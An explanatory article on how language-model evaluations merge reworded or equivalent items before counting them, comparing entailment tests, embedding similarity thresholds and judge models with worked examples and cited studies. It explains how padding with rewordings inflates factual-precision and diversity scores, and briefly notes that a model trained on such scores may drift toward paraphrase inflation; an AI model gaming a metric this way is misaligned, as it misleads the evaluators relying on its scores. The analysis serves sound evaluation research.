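# Merging near-equivalent generated items before counting them: entailment, embedding similarity and model judgments

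## What it means to merge items before counting

Many evaluations of language models work by counting. An evaluator splits a generated biography into separate claims and checks each one, or counts the ideas in a brainstorm or the faults that a system reports in a piece of code. Each of these is an *item*, one unit of generated text that the metric counts. The system under test determines how many items it writes and can repeat the same item in different words, so repetition can raise the score unless the evaluator merges equivalent items first.

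A *merge rule* is a procedure for merging near-equivalent items before counting them. It consists of a *pairwise test*, which determines whether two items are equivalent, and a *grouping rule*, which forms groups from the test results. The *distinct count* is the number of groups.

### How repetition moves a score

A long text usually mixes true and false statements, so judging the whole text right or wrong discards most of the information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) instead breaks a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and checks each against a source such as Wikipedia. The share that the source supports is the text's *factual precision*. In the paper's opening illustration, two flawed texts score 66.7% and 10.0%, while an all-or-nothing rule would give both zero. This measure weights every claim equally and does not adjust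 for claims that repeat each other.

If a text makes 10 distinct claims and the source supports 6 of them, its factual precision is 60%. Suppose the writer then adds 10 rewordings of one supported claim. The source supports those too, so the score rises to 16 out of 20, or 80%, although the reader learns nothing new and the four errors remain. A perfect merge rule would put the original claim and its 10 rewordings in one group. There would then be 10 groups, 6 of them supported, and the score would return to 60%.

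If the source supports s claims out of n, adding k rewordings of a supported claim raises the score from s/n to (s + k)/(n + k), which approaches 100% as k grows. Thirty rewordings would raise the score in the example to 90%. Rewordings can also raise scores substantially in texts of realistic length. In Min and colleagues' data, biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, held about 26 claims each, and the model scored 42.5%. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. If a 26-claim biography had 11 supported claims, adding 26 rewordings of one of them would raise its score to 37 out of 52, or 71%, about the same as PerplexityAI's.

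Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, pointed out this weakness with the example of a biography that says "Biden is a human" ten times and could earn a perfect score. The metric is still in use. *It's All Training* (2026) divides supported facts by all facts and reports the average number of facts beside the score. The average helps a little, since heavy padding would raise it, but it doesn't distinguish 20 different claims from 10 claims and 10 restatements.

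A plain count is even easier to inflate. Ten ideas plus ten rewordings of one of them make a list of 20, which doubles the score until merging brings it back to 10. Adding more rewordings raises the count without limit, and the writer doesn't need to know which ideas are good. Under factual precision, it matters which claim is reworded, because ten rewordings of an *unsupported* claim would lower the 60% to 30% (6 out of 20).

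Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, drew ten responses from each of 20 models to requests with many good answers, such as a request for a riddle or a car recommendation, and merged the responses that offered a user nothing new. A raw count would be ten for every model, but after merging, OpenAI's GPT-4o had 2.88 groups on average and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had 2.04.

Some benchmarks therefore merge items routinely. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a test of systems that write research reports with citations, has a language model extract each statement together with the web page it cites. If several statements cite the same page for exactly the same fact, the model keeps only one. A fact cited to two different pages still counts twice. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) warns that duplicated or low-quality sources can inflate the benchmark's citation count.

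Padding can also be used to check a metric. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) tests a score for new, relevant evidence by lengthening responses with unrelated text, repeats of evidence already in the response, or fresh relevant material from other responses. Unrelated text and repeats changed the score only slightly, while fresh material changed it substantially more. The score should behave this way, though repeats are probably an easier case than rewordings chosen to look new.

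### What a merge rule consists of

Evaluators mostly choose among three pairwise tests. The first uses *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another (if the first is true, the second must be), contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *Bidirectional entailment* counts two items as equivalent when each entails the other. The second test compares *embeddings*, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar content lie close together. The evaluator merges items whose *cosine similarity* exceeds a chosen *threshold*. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, u·v / (|u||v|), and equals 1 when they point the same way. The third test uses an *equivalence judge*, a language model prompted to say whether two items are the same. A classifier trained on human verdicts can replace the language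 model.

After pairs of items are judged for equivalence, the judgments still have to be turned into groups. Twenty items make 190 pairs, so there can be up to 190 yes-or-no answers to combine. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method of measuring how unsure a model is, which samples several answers, tests pairs for shared meaning, then greedily assigns each answer to a group. The number of groups is one of the uncertainty measures the paper compares. A prompt in *MemBubble* (2026) combines judging and grouping by giving a judge model all the responses together and asking it to put each one in exactly one group.

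Database researchers call this entity resolution, the task of working out which records refer to the same person or thing. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) divides it into blocking (setting aside records too different to be worth comparing), matching and combining. Matching is the pairwise test and combining is the grouping rule, so much of what that field has learned applies here.

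For a list to have one correct distinct count, sameness has to be an *equivalence relation*. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) builds its method on the textbook definition, which requires the relation to be reflexive (every item is the same as itself), symmetric (if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A) and transitive (if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C). Any such relation divides a list in only one way, with every item in exactly one group. Pairwise tests can break transitivity in practice. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) cautions about this in trained matchers, and *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes grouping as a second step that many researchers add to enforce transitivity.

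### False merges and missed merges

A *false merge* puts two distinct items in one group, and a rule that makes many false merges is over-merging. A *missed merge* leaves two equivalent items in different groups. How either error affects a score depends on the metric and, for factual precision, on whether the claims are true. The table starts from the text with 10 distinct claims, 6 of them supported. For the missed merges, the text also restates one of those claims once.

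| One mistake | Distinct count (correct: 10) | Factual precision (correct: 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed merge, supported claim | 11 | 7/11 = 64% |
| Missed merge, unsupported claim | 11 | 6/11 = 55% |
| False merge of two supported claims | 9 | 5/9 = 56% |
| False merge of two unsupported claims | 9 | 6/9 = 67% |

When a text is scored by its number of distinct items, every missed merge raises the score and every false merge lowers it. Under factual precision, both mistakes can raise the score, because a missed merge can count the same true claim more than once and a false merge can count several unsupported claims as one. For example, if a rule put all four unsupported claims into one group, the text would score 6 out of 7, or 86%.

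Merge errors that depend on wording are a bigger worry than random ones, which would affect most systems in roughly the same way. The system being measured produces the wording as well as the content, and training can push it towards whatever wording scores well. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) puts a diversity score directly into a model's training objective. The score is a response's average distance from the other responses to the same prompt, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work that optimised models against metrics like FActScore. A model trained this way can drift, without any intent to cheat, towards *paraphrase inflation*, where rewordings that the merge rule fails to match raise the score. A missed-merge rate measured on ordinary text may therefore be too low for text from a system trained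 on the score. False merges penalise a system that has many different things to report in similar language, such as several separate faults in one function.

The incentives reverse when a measure treats fewer groups as better. Kuhn and colleagues use groups to estimate a model's uncertainty. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, is 0.94 over the three wordings and 0.33 once the two Paris answers are grouped. Failing to merge them makes a fairly certain model look uncertain, and merging answers that differ in meaning could hide real uncertainty.

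*A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (2015) sets out entity resolution's standard measures for both mistakes. Pairwise precision is the share of merged pairs that belong together, so false merges lower it. Pairwise recall is the share of pairs belonging together that the rule merged, so missed merges lower it. Neither translates directly into an error in the count. The 11 wordings of one claim in the padding example form 55 pairs. If a rule splits them into groups of 10 and 1, it finds 45 of the pairs, a recall of 82%. If it splits them into groups of 6 and 5, it finds 25, a recall of 45%. The distinct count is too high by exactly one in both cases. A false merge and a missed merge can also cancel out, so the count can be right when the groups are wrong.

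### Three standards of "the same"

Before merging two sentences, an evaluator has to decide what kind of sameness matters, and published merge rules differ on this. Merging database records doesn't require this decision, because whether two records refer to the same person is a fact that someone could in principle check.

The strictest standard in common use requires two items to have *the same truth conditions*, meaning that whatever would make one true would make the other true. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, argue for it from inferentialism, the view that a statement's meaning lies in what one can infer from it and what one can infer it from. If two sentences match in both respects, each must entail the other, and they define a paraphrase this way. "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" easily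 meet this standard.

A looser standard is to merge items that give *the same answer to the question*. The word "Paris" is not a statement and entails nothing by itself, as Kuhn and colleagues observe, but after "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." They therefore attach the question to both answers before running the entailment test. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected over 23,000 human judgments on the related question of whether a system's answer is equivalent to a reference answer or better. This relation suits marking answers against a reference, but it cannot by itself divide a list into groups for merging because it is not symmetric: a better answer may replace the reference, while the reference may not replace the better answer.

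The last standard is *no added value for a reader*. Zhang and colleagues call two responses different if and only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By their account, two retellings of a story with the same plot but different character names are equivalent. The truth-conditions standard would count them as different, because a sentence about one character does not entail the same sentence about another.

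The standards give different results for a pair of answers in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). Someone asked a model when the digital service of BSkyB, a British broadcaster, was launched. One sampled answer gave 1998, and others gave 1 October 1998. Their truth conditions differ, because the full date entails the year but not the reverse. As answers to the question, they are the same for anyone who only wanted the year. Added value depends on which answer the reader has already seen, which the definition doesn't specify. The full date adds a day and a month to "1998", but "1998" adds nothing to the full date. The clustering in the experiment kept the two answers apart, and the method wrongly flagged the model as making up its answer. Farquhar and colleagues thought the difference between day and year "probably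 irrelevant" in that context, and concluded that clustering requires context and judgement.

Similarity also comes in degrees, so a merge rule needs a threshold. *GENIE* (2026), a measure of novelty, compares two answers on a scale from 1 (completely different) to 4 (interchangeable). A 3 means the same general idea with notable differences in scope, emphasis or added detail. The two launch dates would plausibly score a 3, and however accurate the pairwise test is, evaluators still have to decide whether a 3 counts as a match. They do not always define the threshold clearly. The prompt in *MemBubble* tells the judge to separate responses when a user would "learn something new" from the other, but also to group responses that give equivalent answers to the question "regardless of any additional explanations". A response with the same answer and an informative explanation meets the conditions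 for both separating and grouping.

The right merge therefore depends on what the evaluator is counting. In a count of different answers to one question, the two launch dates should count as one item. In a check of factual claims, they look like two, because a source could support the year and contradict the day. But if both are counted, a writer can raise the number of supported claims by following each precise claim with a vaguer version, so even the strictest of the three standards allows padding.

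## Testing whether two items entail each other

Bidirectional entailment applies the truth-conditions standard. The idea is old in linguistics, and Kuhn and colleagues cite a 1968 paper on paraphrase. As far as they knew, they were the first to use it in question answering to find answers with the same meaning. Several later papers build on their version.

### Running the test

For two answers to the same question, Kuhn and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

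1. Attach the question to each answer, which gives "What is the capital of France? Paris" and "What is the capital of France? It is Paris".
2. Join the two texts with a separator and pass them to an NLI model, which labels the step from the first to the second as entailment, neutral or contradiction.
3. Swap the two texts and run the model again.
4. Count the answers as equivalent only if both labels are "entailment".

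Their NLI model was a version of DeBERTa-large, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned on MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. Farquhar and colleagues kept the procedure but also tried general-purpose language models as labellers. They gave the model the question and two possible answers, asked whether the first semantically entails the second, and allowed only the three NLI labels as a reply. For sentence-length answers they chose OpenAI's GPT-3.5, because its labels agreed well with those of human raters and helped to detect made-up answers.

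Each pair needs two labels, so the 190 pairs in a list of 20 items could take 380 runs. Kuhn and colleagues usually need fewer, because they compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group. Their NLI model is also small, and they say that comparing a pair takes much less time than generating a single token (a word or piece of a word) with the large model that wrote the answers.

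They sampled ten answers to each question from a model with 30 billion parameters and counted the groups. On TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, the answers formed an average of 1.89 groups when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77. The number of groups therefore tracks the model's uncertainty to some extent. This is only indirect evidence that the groups are right, since an unsure model may vary its wording as well as its meaning. However, the test also agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 90% of the time.

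### Why mutual entailment might amount to sameness

Nighojkar and Licato hold that two statements mean the same thing only if each entails the other. Every statement follows from itself, so two statements with the same inferential connections must also follow from each other.

The argument also works in reverse. If A and B entail each other, anything that follows from A also follows from B, because B entails A. Anything that implies A also implies B, because A entails B. A and B therefore have the same inferential connections, so an inferentialist has no grounds for saying that their meanings differ.

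The reverse argument, that two items mean the same if they entail each other, is easier to dispute. In classical logic, any two statements that cannot be false entail each other, so a count of mathematical results would wrongly treat "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" as one item. An inferentialist could reply that only inferences people can actually draw between the statements should count, but that is a narrower idea than logical entailment. Kuhn and colleagues wrote that two texts mean the same "if and only if" they entail each other. Farquhar and colleagues, who include all three earlier authors, wrote "only if" and acknowledged that mutual entailment does not always guarantee equivalent meanings. The difference probably matters little for ordinary factual claims, which could be either true or false.

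The gap between entailment and an NLI model's label is bigger. Nighojkar and Licato use one symbol for mutual implication as a concept and another for mutual implication as determined by their own NLI model. The philosophical argument supports only the concept. Rewording a sentence can change a model's labels, and Kuhn and colleagues note that their test sometimes accepts pairs that are "not *quite* equivalent".

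### Why the question has to be included

Without the question, "Paris" is not a claim, and "It is Paris" is ambiguous because "it" could be a capital, the destination of a train or the setting of a novel. Neither answer clearly entails the other, so an NLI model would probably not label either direction as entailment, and the two would stay in separate groups. If the question is included with each answer, they entail each other.

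Leaving out the question can also cause false merges if the evaluator pools answers to several questions. "Paris" might answer one question about a capital and another about a singer's birthplace. The two answers make different claims, but any reasonable test would merge them because the strings are identical.

Claims from a biography don't come with a question, so for each claim, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write six questions the claim might have answered. They then generated three new answers to each question and compared them with the original claim. The questions sometimes missed the point of the claim, and Farquhar and colleagues name this step as the procedure's main source of errors. When an evaluator compares claims directly, each one at least has to be self-contained, so "He was born in 1947" needs the person's name, just as "Paris" needs its question.

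Attaching the question to each answer fills in missing content, but it doesn't specify how precise an answer has to be. Farquhar and colleagues included the question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, and "1998" was still separated from "1 October 1998". Even with the question attached, the test requires the two claims to have the same truth conditions, not just to give the same answer to the question.

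### Thresholds and looser versions

An NLI model assigns each of three labels a probability, and these sum to 1. If the evaluator takes the most probable label, it can choose "entailment" at a probability just over one third, for example 0.36 against 0.33 and 0.31. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the probability of entailment to exceed a threshold τ in both directions. A τ of 0.5 or more is at least as strict as taking the top label, because a label with more than half the probability is always the most probable. A τ below one third is at least as lenient.

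Hu and colleagues use the test to train a model that searches for information. They sample answers with and without the retrieved evidence and group them by meaning. The model earns a reward when the evidence raises the probability of the group that contains the correct answer. A false merge could therefore reward evidence that led to a wrong answer, and a missed merge could withhold the reward when a correct answer is worded unusually. A separate reward for a final answer that exactly matches the reference should limit the damage from false merges.

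The two directional scores can also be combined by averaging them or taking the higher one. Suppose the entailment probability is 0.95 from a detailed answer to a vague one and 0.10 in the other direction. If both scores must exceed τ, the pair stays separate at any ordinary threshold because the lower score is only 0.10. McCabe and colleagues describe a measure from earlier work that averages the two scores, here 0.525, and uses the averages to estimate the number of groups on a continuous scale. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues, 2024) uses the higher score, 0.95, so entailment in one direction is enough.

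For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used DeBERTa, which they found had slightly lower recall than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They therefore loosened the test to what they call a "non-defeating" check, which accepts a pair if at least one answer entails the other and neither contradicts the other. The table compares this check with the strict test, using the labels a careful reader would give.

| Pair | First to second | Second to first | Strict test | Non-defeating test |
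|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" / "It is Paris" (capital of France) | entailment | entailment | merge | merge |
| "1 October 1998" / "1998" (launch date) | entailment | neutral | separate | merge |
| "1 October 1998" / "3 March 1998" (launch date) | contradiction | contradiction | separate | separate |
| "Curie was born in Warsaw" / "Curie won two Nobel Prizes" | neutral | neutral | separate | separate |

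The last row shows that a lack of contradiction is not enough reason to merge two claims. Most facts about a person are compatible with one another, so a rule that merged all compatible claims could reduce a consistent biography to a single item.

If the labels were perfect, the non-defeating test would give the same results as accepting entailment in one direction, because when A entails B, B cannot contradict A unless A is impossible. Banning contradictions therefore mainly helps when an NLI model mistakenly labels one direction as entailment and the other as contradiction. Farquhar and colleagues also chose DeBERTa for the biographies partly by how well the whole method detected false claims in training data. That is a sensible way to build a detector, but it doesn't show that the looser test counts distinct items more accurately.

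### When one item adds a detail

A single added detail can mean that one item entails the other but not the reverse. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui argue in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) that this makes bidirectional entailment too sensitive, so it overestimates a model's uncertainty. They give three pairs of answers that the test, run with DeBERTa-large, did not count as equivalent even though their embeddings had high cosine similarity. They don't report which direction failed, so the reason for each failure has to be inferred from the sentences.

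One pair answers what happens when you heat ice. The first answer is "Heating ice will eventually boil after becoming water", and the second is "When ice is heated, it melts into water before boiling." Their cosine similarity is 0.893. Grewal and colleagues attribute the NLI model's result to the different order in which the answers give the information. Both describe ice turning to water and the water then boiling, and almost any reader would treat them as the same. A very strict reader could object that "before boiling" doesn't guarantee that the water boils, since a pan taken off the heat before boiling never boils. The first answer is also ungrammatical, which may have affected the NLI model's output. This pair is the best case for calling the result an error, even under the truth-conditions standard.

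The case is weaker for the question of what mammals have in common. The two answers are "Mammals are warm-blooded and have hair or fur" and "All mammals (like humans and dogs) are warm-blooded creatures with hair." Their cosine similarity is 0.927, higher than for the ice pair. Grewal and colleagues point to the added examples. The second answer does claim that humans and dogs are mammals, which doesn't follow from the first. It also says "hair" where the first says "hair or fur", and having hair or fur doesn't entail having hair (though a biologist might say that fur is hair). Under the truth-conditions standard, it is correct to keep these answers separate.

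Counting the two answers as different is a mistake if the evaluator wants to know whether the model gave the same answer, because both name warm blood and hair, and the examples of mammals don't help answer the question. If the evaluator wants to know whether the extra words add value, it depends on the reader. Most adults would learn nothing from "like humans and dogs", but a young child might.

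The third pair, with a cosine similarity of 0.974, is about what mitochondria do. In one answer they produce energy "for the cells", and in the other they provide it "to cells in the body". Grewal and colleagues observe that the added phrase makes the second claim less general. It is also possible to provide energy without producing it. The truth conditions again arguably differ, although the answer to the question is the same.

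Only the ice pair looks like an error whichever standard the evaluator adopts. The other two are errors for Grewal and colleagues, who want to measure how unsure a model is about its answer. Someone checking every claim against a source might want to keep the mammal answers separate, because a source could support the statement about mammals in general without mentioning dogs.

Three examples are also too few to show how often the problem occurs. Grewal and colleagues offer some broader evidence by comparing semantic entropy, the uncertainty measure that Kuhn and colleagues built on the entailment test, with a measure based on average cosine similarity. On NQ Open, a set of real search questions, the cosine measure classified 9 to 18 percentage points more of the correct answers as reliable, depending on the model, but also 5 to 10 points more of the incorrect ones. This is consistent with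 strict entailment splitting answers too finely. But the cosine measure never forms groups, and semantic entropy also depends on the probability of each answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairwise test.

The problem gets worse as items get longer. If each detail in one answer independently had a 95% chance of appearing in the other, ten details would all match only about 60% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about longer passages, which contain many claims and may agree on only some of them.

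Splitting the items into separate claims before testing them lets a shared claim merge even when one item contains extra information. The first mammal answer makes two claims, that mammals are warm-blooded and that they have hair or fur. The second makes four, that mammals are warm-blooded, that they have hair, that humans are mammals and that dogs are mammals. The strict test would merge the two claims about warm blood, leaving five groups from six claims. It would still keep "hair" and "hair or fur" apart, because the first entails the second but not the reverse.

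### What merging on one-way entailment would do

Kaur and colleagues defend the looser rule with two answers to a question about France's capital. One is "Paris". The other also names Paris, but calls it iconic and romantic and adds that its history goes back more than 2,000 years. The long answer entails the short one but not vice versa, so the strict test separates them, although both answer the question the same way. The looser rule takes the higher of the two entailment scores and so groups them together.

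Under the same rule, a writer could not raise the distinct count by adding vaguer versions of precise claims. For example, "The service launched in 1998" would merge with "The service launched on 1 October 1998". In the mammal example, "hair" would merge with "hair or fur", which would reduce the count from five to four.

A vague item can link items that contradict each other. "1998" follows from both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", so it merges with either, although the two dates cannot both be right. Refusing to merge contradictory items doesn't prevent this, because "1998" contradicts neither date. The grouping rule then determines whether all three end up in one group.

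An item with several claims causes the opposite problem. "Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" entails both of the separate claims in the last row of the table, so it could put two unrelated facts in one group. Kaur and colleagues' long answer about Paris would also match an answer that mentioned only the city's age. This matters less in their setting because every answer responds to the same question, but in a list of claims from a biography, it could cause separate facts to be counted as one.

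Kaur and colleagues changed the grouping rule at the same time as they loosened the test, so their results don't show how much the looser test helps by itself. They measured the accuracy of a model's answers when it declines the questions it is least sure about, averaged over two models. With GPT-4 as the grader and scores adjusted for answer length, this measure rose only slightly, from 84.56 with Kuhn and colleagues' method to 85.21 with theirs on CoQA, and from 84.67 to 85.29 on TriviaQA.

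Merging on one-way entailment also forces the evaluator to choose which item represents the group. If a source confirms 1998 but gives a different day, the group counts as supported when "1998" represents it and as unsupported when the full date does. The evaluator could avoid some of these problems by deleting the less specific item whenever entailment runs only one way, instead of merging the two. With "1998" and the two conflicting dates, this would remove "1998" and correctly leave two items. It would still fail on the compound claim about Curie, because deleting both simple claims would leave one item instead of two. The evaluator would therefore have to split compound items before comparing them.

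## Comparing embeddings against a threshold

An NLI model reads two items together, so it has to run separately on every pair. An embedding model, or *encoder*, turns each item into a vector on its own, and comparing two vectors takes only a little arithmetic. This method needs much less computation, but a difference between two items can affect the result only if their vectors reflect it.

### Turning two texts into one number

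The evaluator encodes every item and checks the cosine similarity of each pair against the threshold. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder produces 512 numbers for each text, but the calculation works the same way with two. Take three items with the vectors A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3) and C = (5, 0), each of length 5. The formula u·v / (|u||v|) gives:

- A and B: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96
- B and C: (4 × 5 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.80
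- A and C: (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.60

Matching items by a similarity threshold isn't transitive. Item A can match B, and B can match C, without A matching C. For example, at a threshold of 0.75, A and C match B if each has a similarity of 0.8 to it, but their similarity to each other can be as low as 2 × 0.8² − 1 = 0.28.

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show that one item adds a detail to the other. But it can still be high enough to group the two items despite that detail. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives six answers to a question about the third planet from the sun that together name Earth, Saturn and Mars. Its embedding method sorted them into three groups, while bidirectional entailment sorted them into five. For example, the entailment test separated "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" from "The answer is Saturn" because the first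 entails the second but not vice versa.

### Why closeness of topic is not sameness

Developers usually train encoders on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Training raises the similarity within these pairs and lowers it between texts from different pairs. Texts from different pairs are mostly about different things, so an encoder can do well in training by recognising the topic. SPECTER2, an encoder for scientific papers, was trained on citations. A citation is good evidence that two papers are on related subjects, but weak evidence that they make the same claim.

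*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes two ideas for washing clothes with microbubbles. In one, the bubbles stick to the dirt and float it away. In the other, ultrasound shakes the bubbles so they knock the dirt loose. The ideas share a topic and much of their vocabulary, but someone counting ways to clean clothes would want to count them separately.

Yang and colleagues showed 12 people with engineering experience an original idea and two variants, and asked which variant was more similar to the original. Two widely used encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, agreed with the majority on 51% and 52% of the 233 comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. The comparisons were deliberately hard, and accuracy varied widely by type of comparison. Text-embedding-3-small was right 94% of the time when only one variant kept the original's core mechanism and both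 changed how to carry it out. It was right 3% of the time when both variants kept the mechanism and only one kept the way of carrying it out. That is far below chance, so something about the variants, perhaps their wording, must have consistently favoured the wrong one. These results also don't give an error rate for a fixed threshold, because the task was to choose the closer of two ideas.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on thresholds in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They used text-embedding-3-small to compare responses from 43 models. Responses to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. To measure how similar different ideas can be when they answer the same prompt, they had Claude Fable 5 label the core idea of 100 responses to each of 15 prompts. Pairs with different labels had a median similarity of 0.70,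 and 20% exceeded 0.8. When they instead grouped responses to 50 prompts by their embeddings, pairs from different groups had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% exceeded 0.8. They acknowledge that this second measure is partly circular, because the groups come from the same embeddings as the similarities.

At the lower rate, a list of 20 different ideas answering one prompt would produce about 38 false matches among its 190 pairs. Cosine similarity still carries some information, and Schaeffer and colleagues call it a modest predictor of whether two responses express the same idea. In the 2025 study they re-examined, the pairs answering the same prompt included many real repeats, and at least 61% of all those pairs scored above 0.8.

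*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports a test in which a language model rephrased all 400 product ideas in a pool, some written by people and some by GPT-4. Comparing embedding similarities before and after the rephrasing suggested that they reflect differences in substance more than in style. This is encouraging for using embeddings to merge reworded items, but an encoder that tracked only the topic could produce the same result.

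### The 4,000 research ideas

The best-known use of the test is in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which compared research ideas from a language model with ideas from experts. The researchers expected only a few of the model's ideas to be good, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ones on each of seven topics and planned to pick the best. The prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them.

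Si and colleagues encoded the ideas with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and compared each with every earlier idea on the same topic, counting it as a duplicate if its similarity to any of them exceeded 0.8. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch and the running total of non-duplicates levelled off, so they concluded that generating more ideas mostly produced repeats.

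They chose 0.8 "based on manual inspection", and an appendix gives three randomly sampled ideas about measuring a model's uncertainty, each with its nearest neighbour:

- At 0.70, one idea has the model narrow or widen a confidence interval step by step, and the other has it restate its confidence at checkpoints. These look like two ideas.
- At 0.77, both ideas borrow "quantum superposition" as a metaphor for considering several answers at once. They differ in how they combine the answers, and a reader could reasonably count one idea or two.
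- At 0.81, both ideas break a question repeatedly into smaller parts, estimate confidence for each and combine the results. They look like one idea.

The examples make 0.8 seem plausible, but three pairs are too few to establish an error rate. The account of the deduplication doesn't mention a hand check to show how many of the discarded ideas were distinct. The sample is also odd, because if only 5% of ideas had no match above 0.8, a random draw of three would include two such ideas less than 1% of the time. The examples may have come from a smaller pool, or this topic may have had fewer duplicates than average.

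Even a low rate of false matches could have greatly reduced the count, because the last idea was compared with 3,999 earlier ones. Suppose all 4,000 ideas were different and each pair had a 1 in 200 chance of wrongly scoring above 0.8. An idea with k predecessors would be kept with probability 0.995^k. Adding up these probabilities gives (1 − 0.995^4000) / 0.005, or about 200 ideas kept, and the running total would level off in the same way.

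In practice, false matches would not be independent like this, because they would be most common among ideas on the same subtopic. Claude very probably did repeat itself a lot, but the levelling off doesn't by itself show that the model had run out of ideas.

The 5% figure is also a 2024 result for one model and one way of prompting it. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same 0.80 threshold to pools of 990 ideas, including some by GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. It links ideas whose similarity is above the threshold and counts each connected group as one concept. By this measure, a human pool was 98.8% unique. Default prompts gave the least varied model pools, while prompts that combined personas with step-by-step reasoning gave pools more varied than the human one. The tasks and pool sizes differ too much for a direct comparison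 with the 5%, but the results suggest that prompting can change such a count considerably.

### Estimating how many ideas a model has

Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, also used a threshold of 0.8, but with the Universal Sentence Encoder. They asked GPT-4 for products that would sell to college students for under $50. In each long session the model wrote about 1,200 ideas with all its earlier ones in context, and a new idea counted as a repeat if its similarity to any earlier idea was 0.8 or more. With a basic prompt, 13.8% of ideas were repeats. This fell to 11.7% when the prompt had the model list short titles, make them bolder and more different, and then write descriptions.

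They then estimated how many unique ideas each prompt could eventually produce, using a method like one that ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a pond. The more often a marked fish turns up again, the smaller the pond probably is. If N ideas include u unique ones, the method solves

u = (1/a)(1 − e^(−aN))

for a, and takes 1/a as the size of the pool. The estimates were about 3,700 ideas for the basic prompt and 4,700 for the stepwise one.

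A false match affects the estimate in the same way as a true repeat. An estimate of 3,700 corresponds to an a of about 0.00027, or roughly 27 matches per 100,000 pairs. If 10 of those 27 were false, the corrected estimate would be about 5,900. Missed merges would make the estimate too high.

Meincke and colleagues say that they established the threshold "by testing" and give six scored pairs with comments, which the table summarises.

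| Pair of products | Similarity | Their comment |
|---|---|---|
| Heated mug / desk lamp | 0.36 | different ideas, similar text structure |
| Charging wristband / storage belt | 0.55 | not too similar, but a fairly high score |
| Light-up highlighters / desk lamp | 0.59 | similar goal |
| Hand-crank charger / binder with a power bank | 0.69 | solve a very similar problem |
| Gel seat cushion / memory-foam seat cushion | 0.74 | almost identical |
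| Two clothing repair kits | 0.82 | identical |

The ranking is sensible, but with this threshold the two "almost identical" cushions count as separate ideas. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the evaluator cares about the need the cushions meet or their material.

Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that a different encoder could give dramatically different results and that they don't know how closely cosine similarity follows human judgments of similarity. Two statements of the same idea should score 1 even if they are in different languages or one contains redundant information, but in practice they don't. The researchers still preferred embeddings to human raters because human ratings are subjective, can be swayed by sentence structure and length, and are impractical to collect for every pair in a pool of 100 ideas.

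### Why 0.8 means different things

With almost the same threshold, Si and colleagues found 95% repeats and Meincke and colleagues found 13.8%. Part of the difference arises because longer lists contain more repeats, but by the equation above, a pool of 3,700 would yield only about 39% repeats in a list of 4,000. Claude may have repeated itself more than GPT-4 did, but the encoder, the length of the texts and the subject also differed, and each of these changes what a similarity of 0.8 means.

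Similarity scores fall in very different ranges depending on the encoder. *HindSight* (2026) reports SPECTER2 similarities concentrated between 0.91 and 0.98 for texts about AI and machine learning, so it sets its threshold at 0.96. A threshold of 0.8 would match nearly every pair. Meincke and colleagues, using another encoder, found an average similarity of 0.38 between ideas from the same basic prompt, well below 0.8. With text-embedding-3-small, Schaeffer and colleagues found similarities of about 0.70 even between different ideas.

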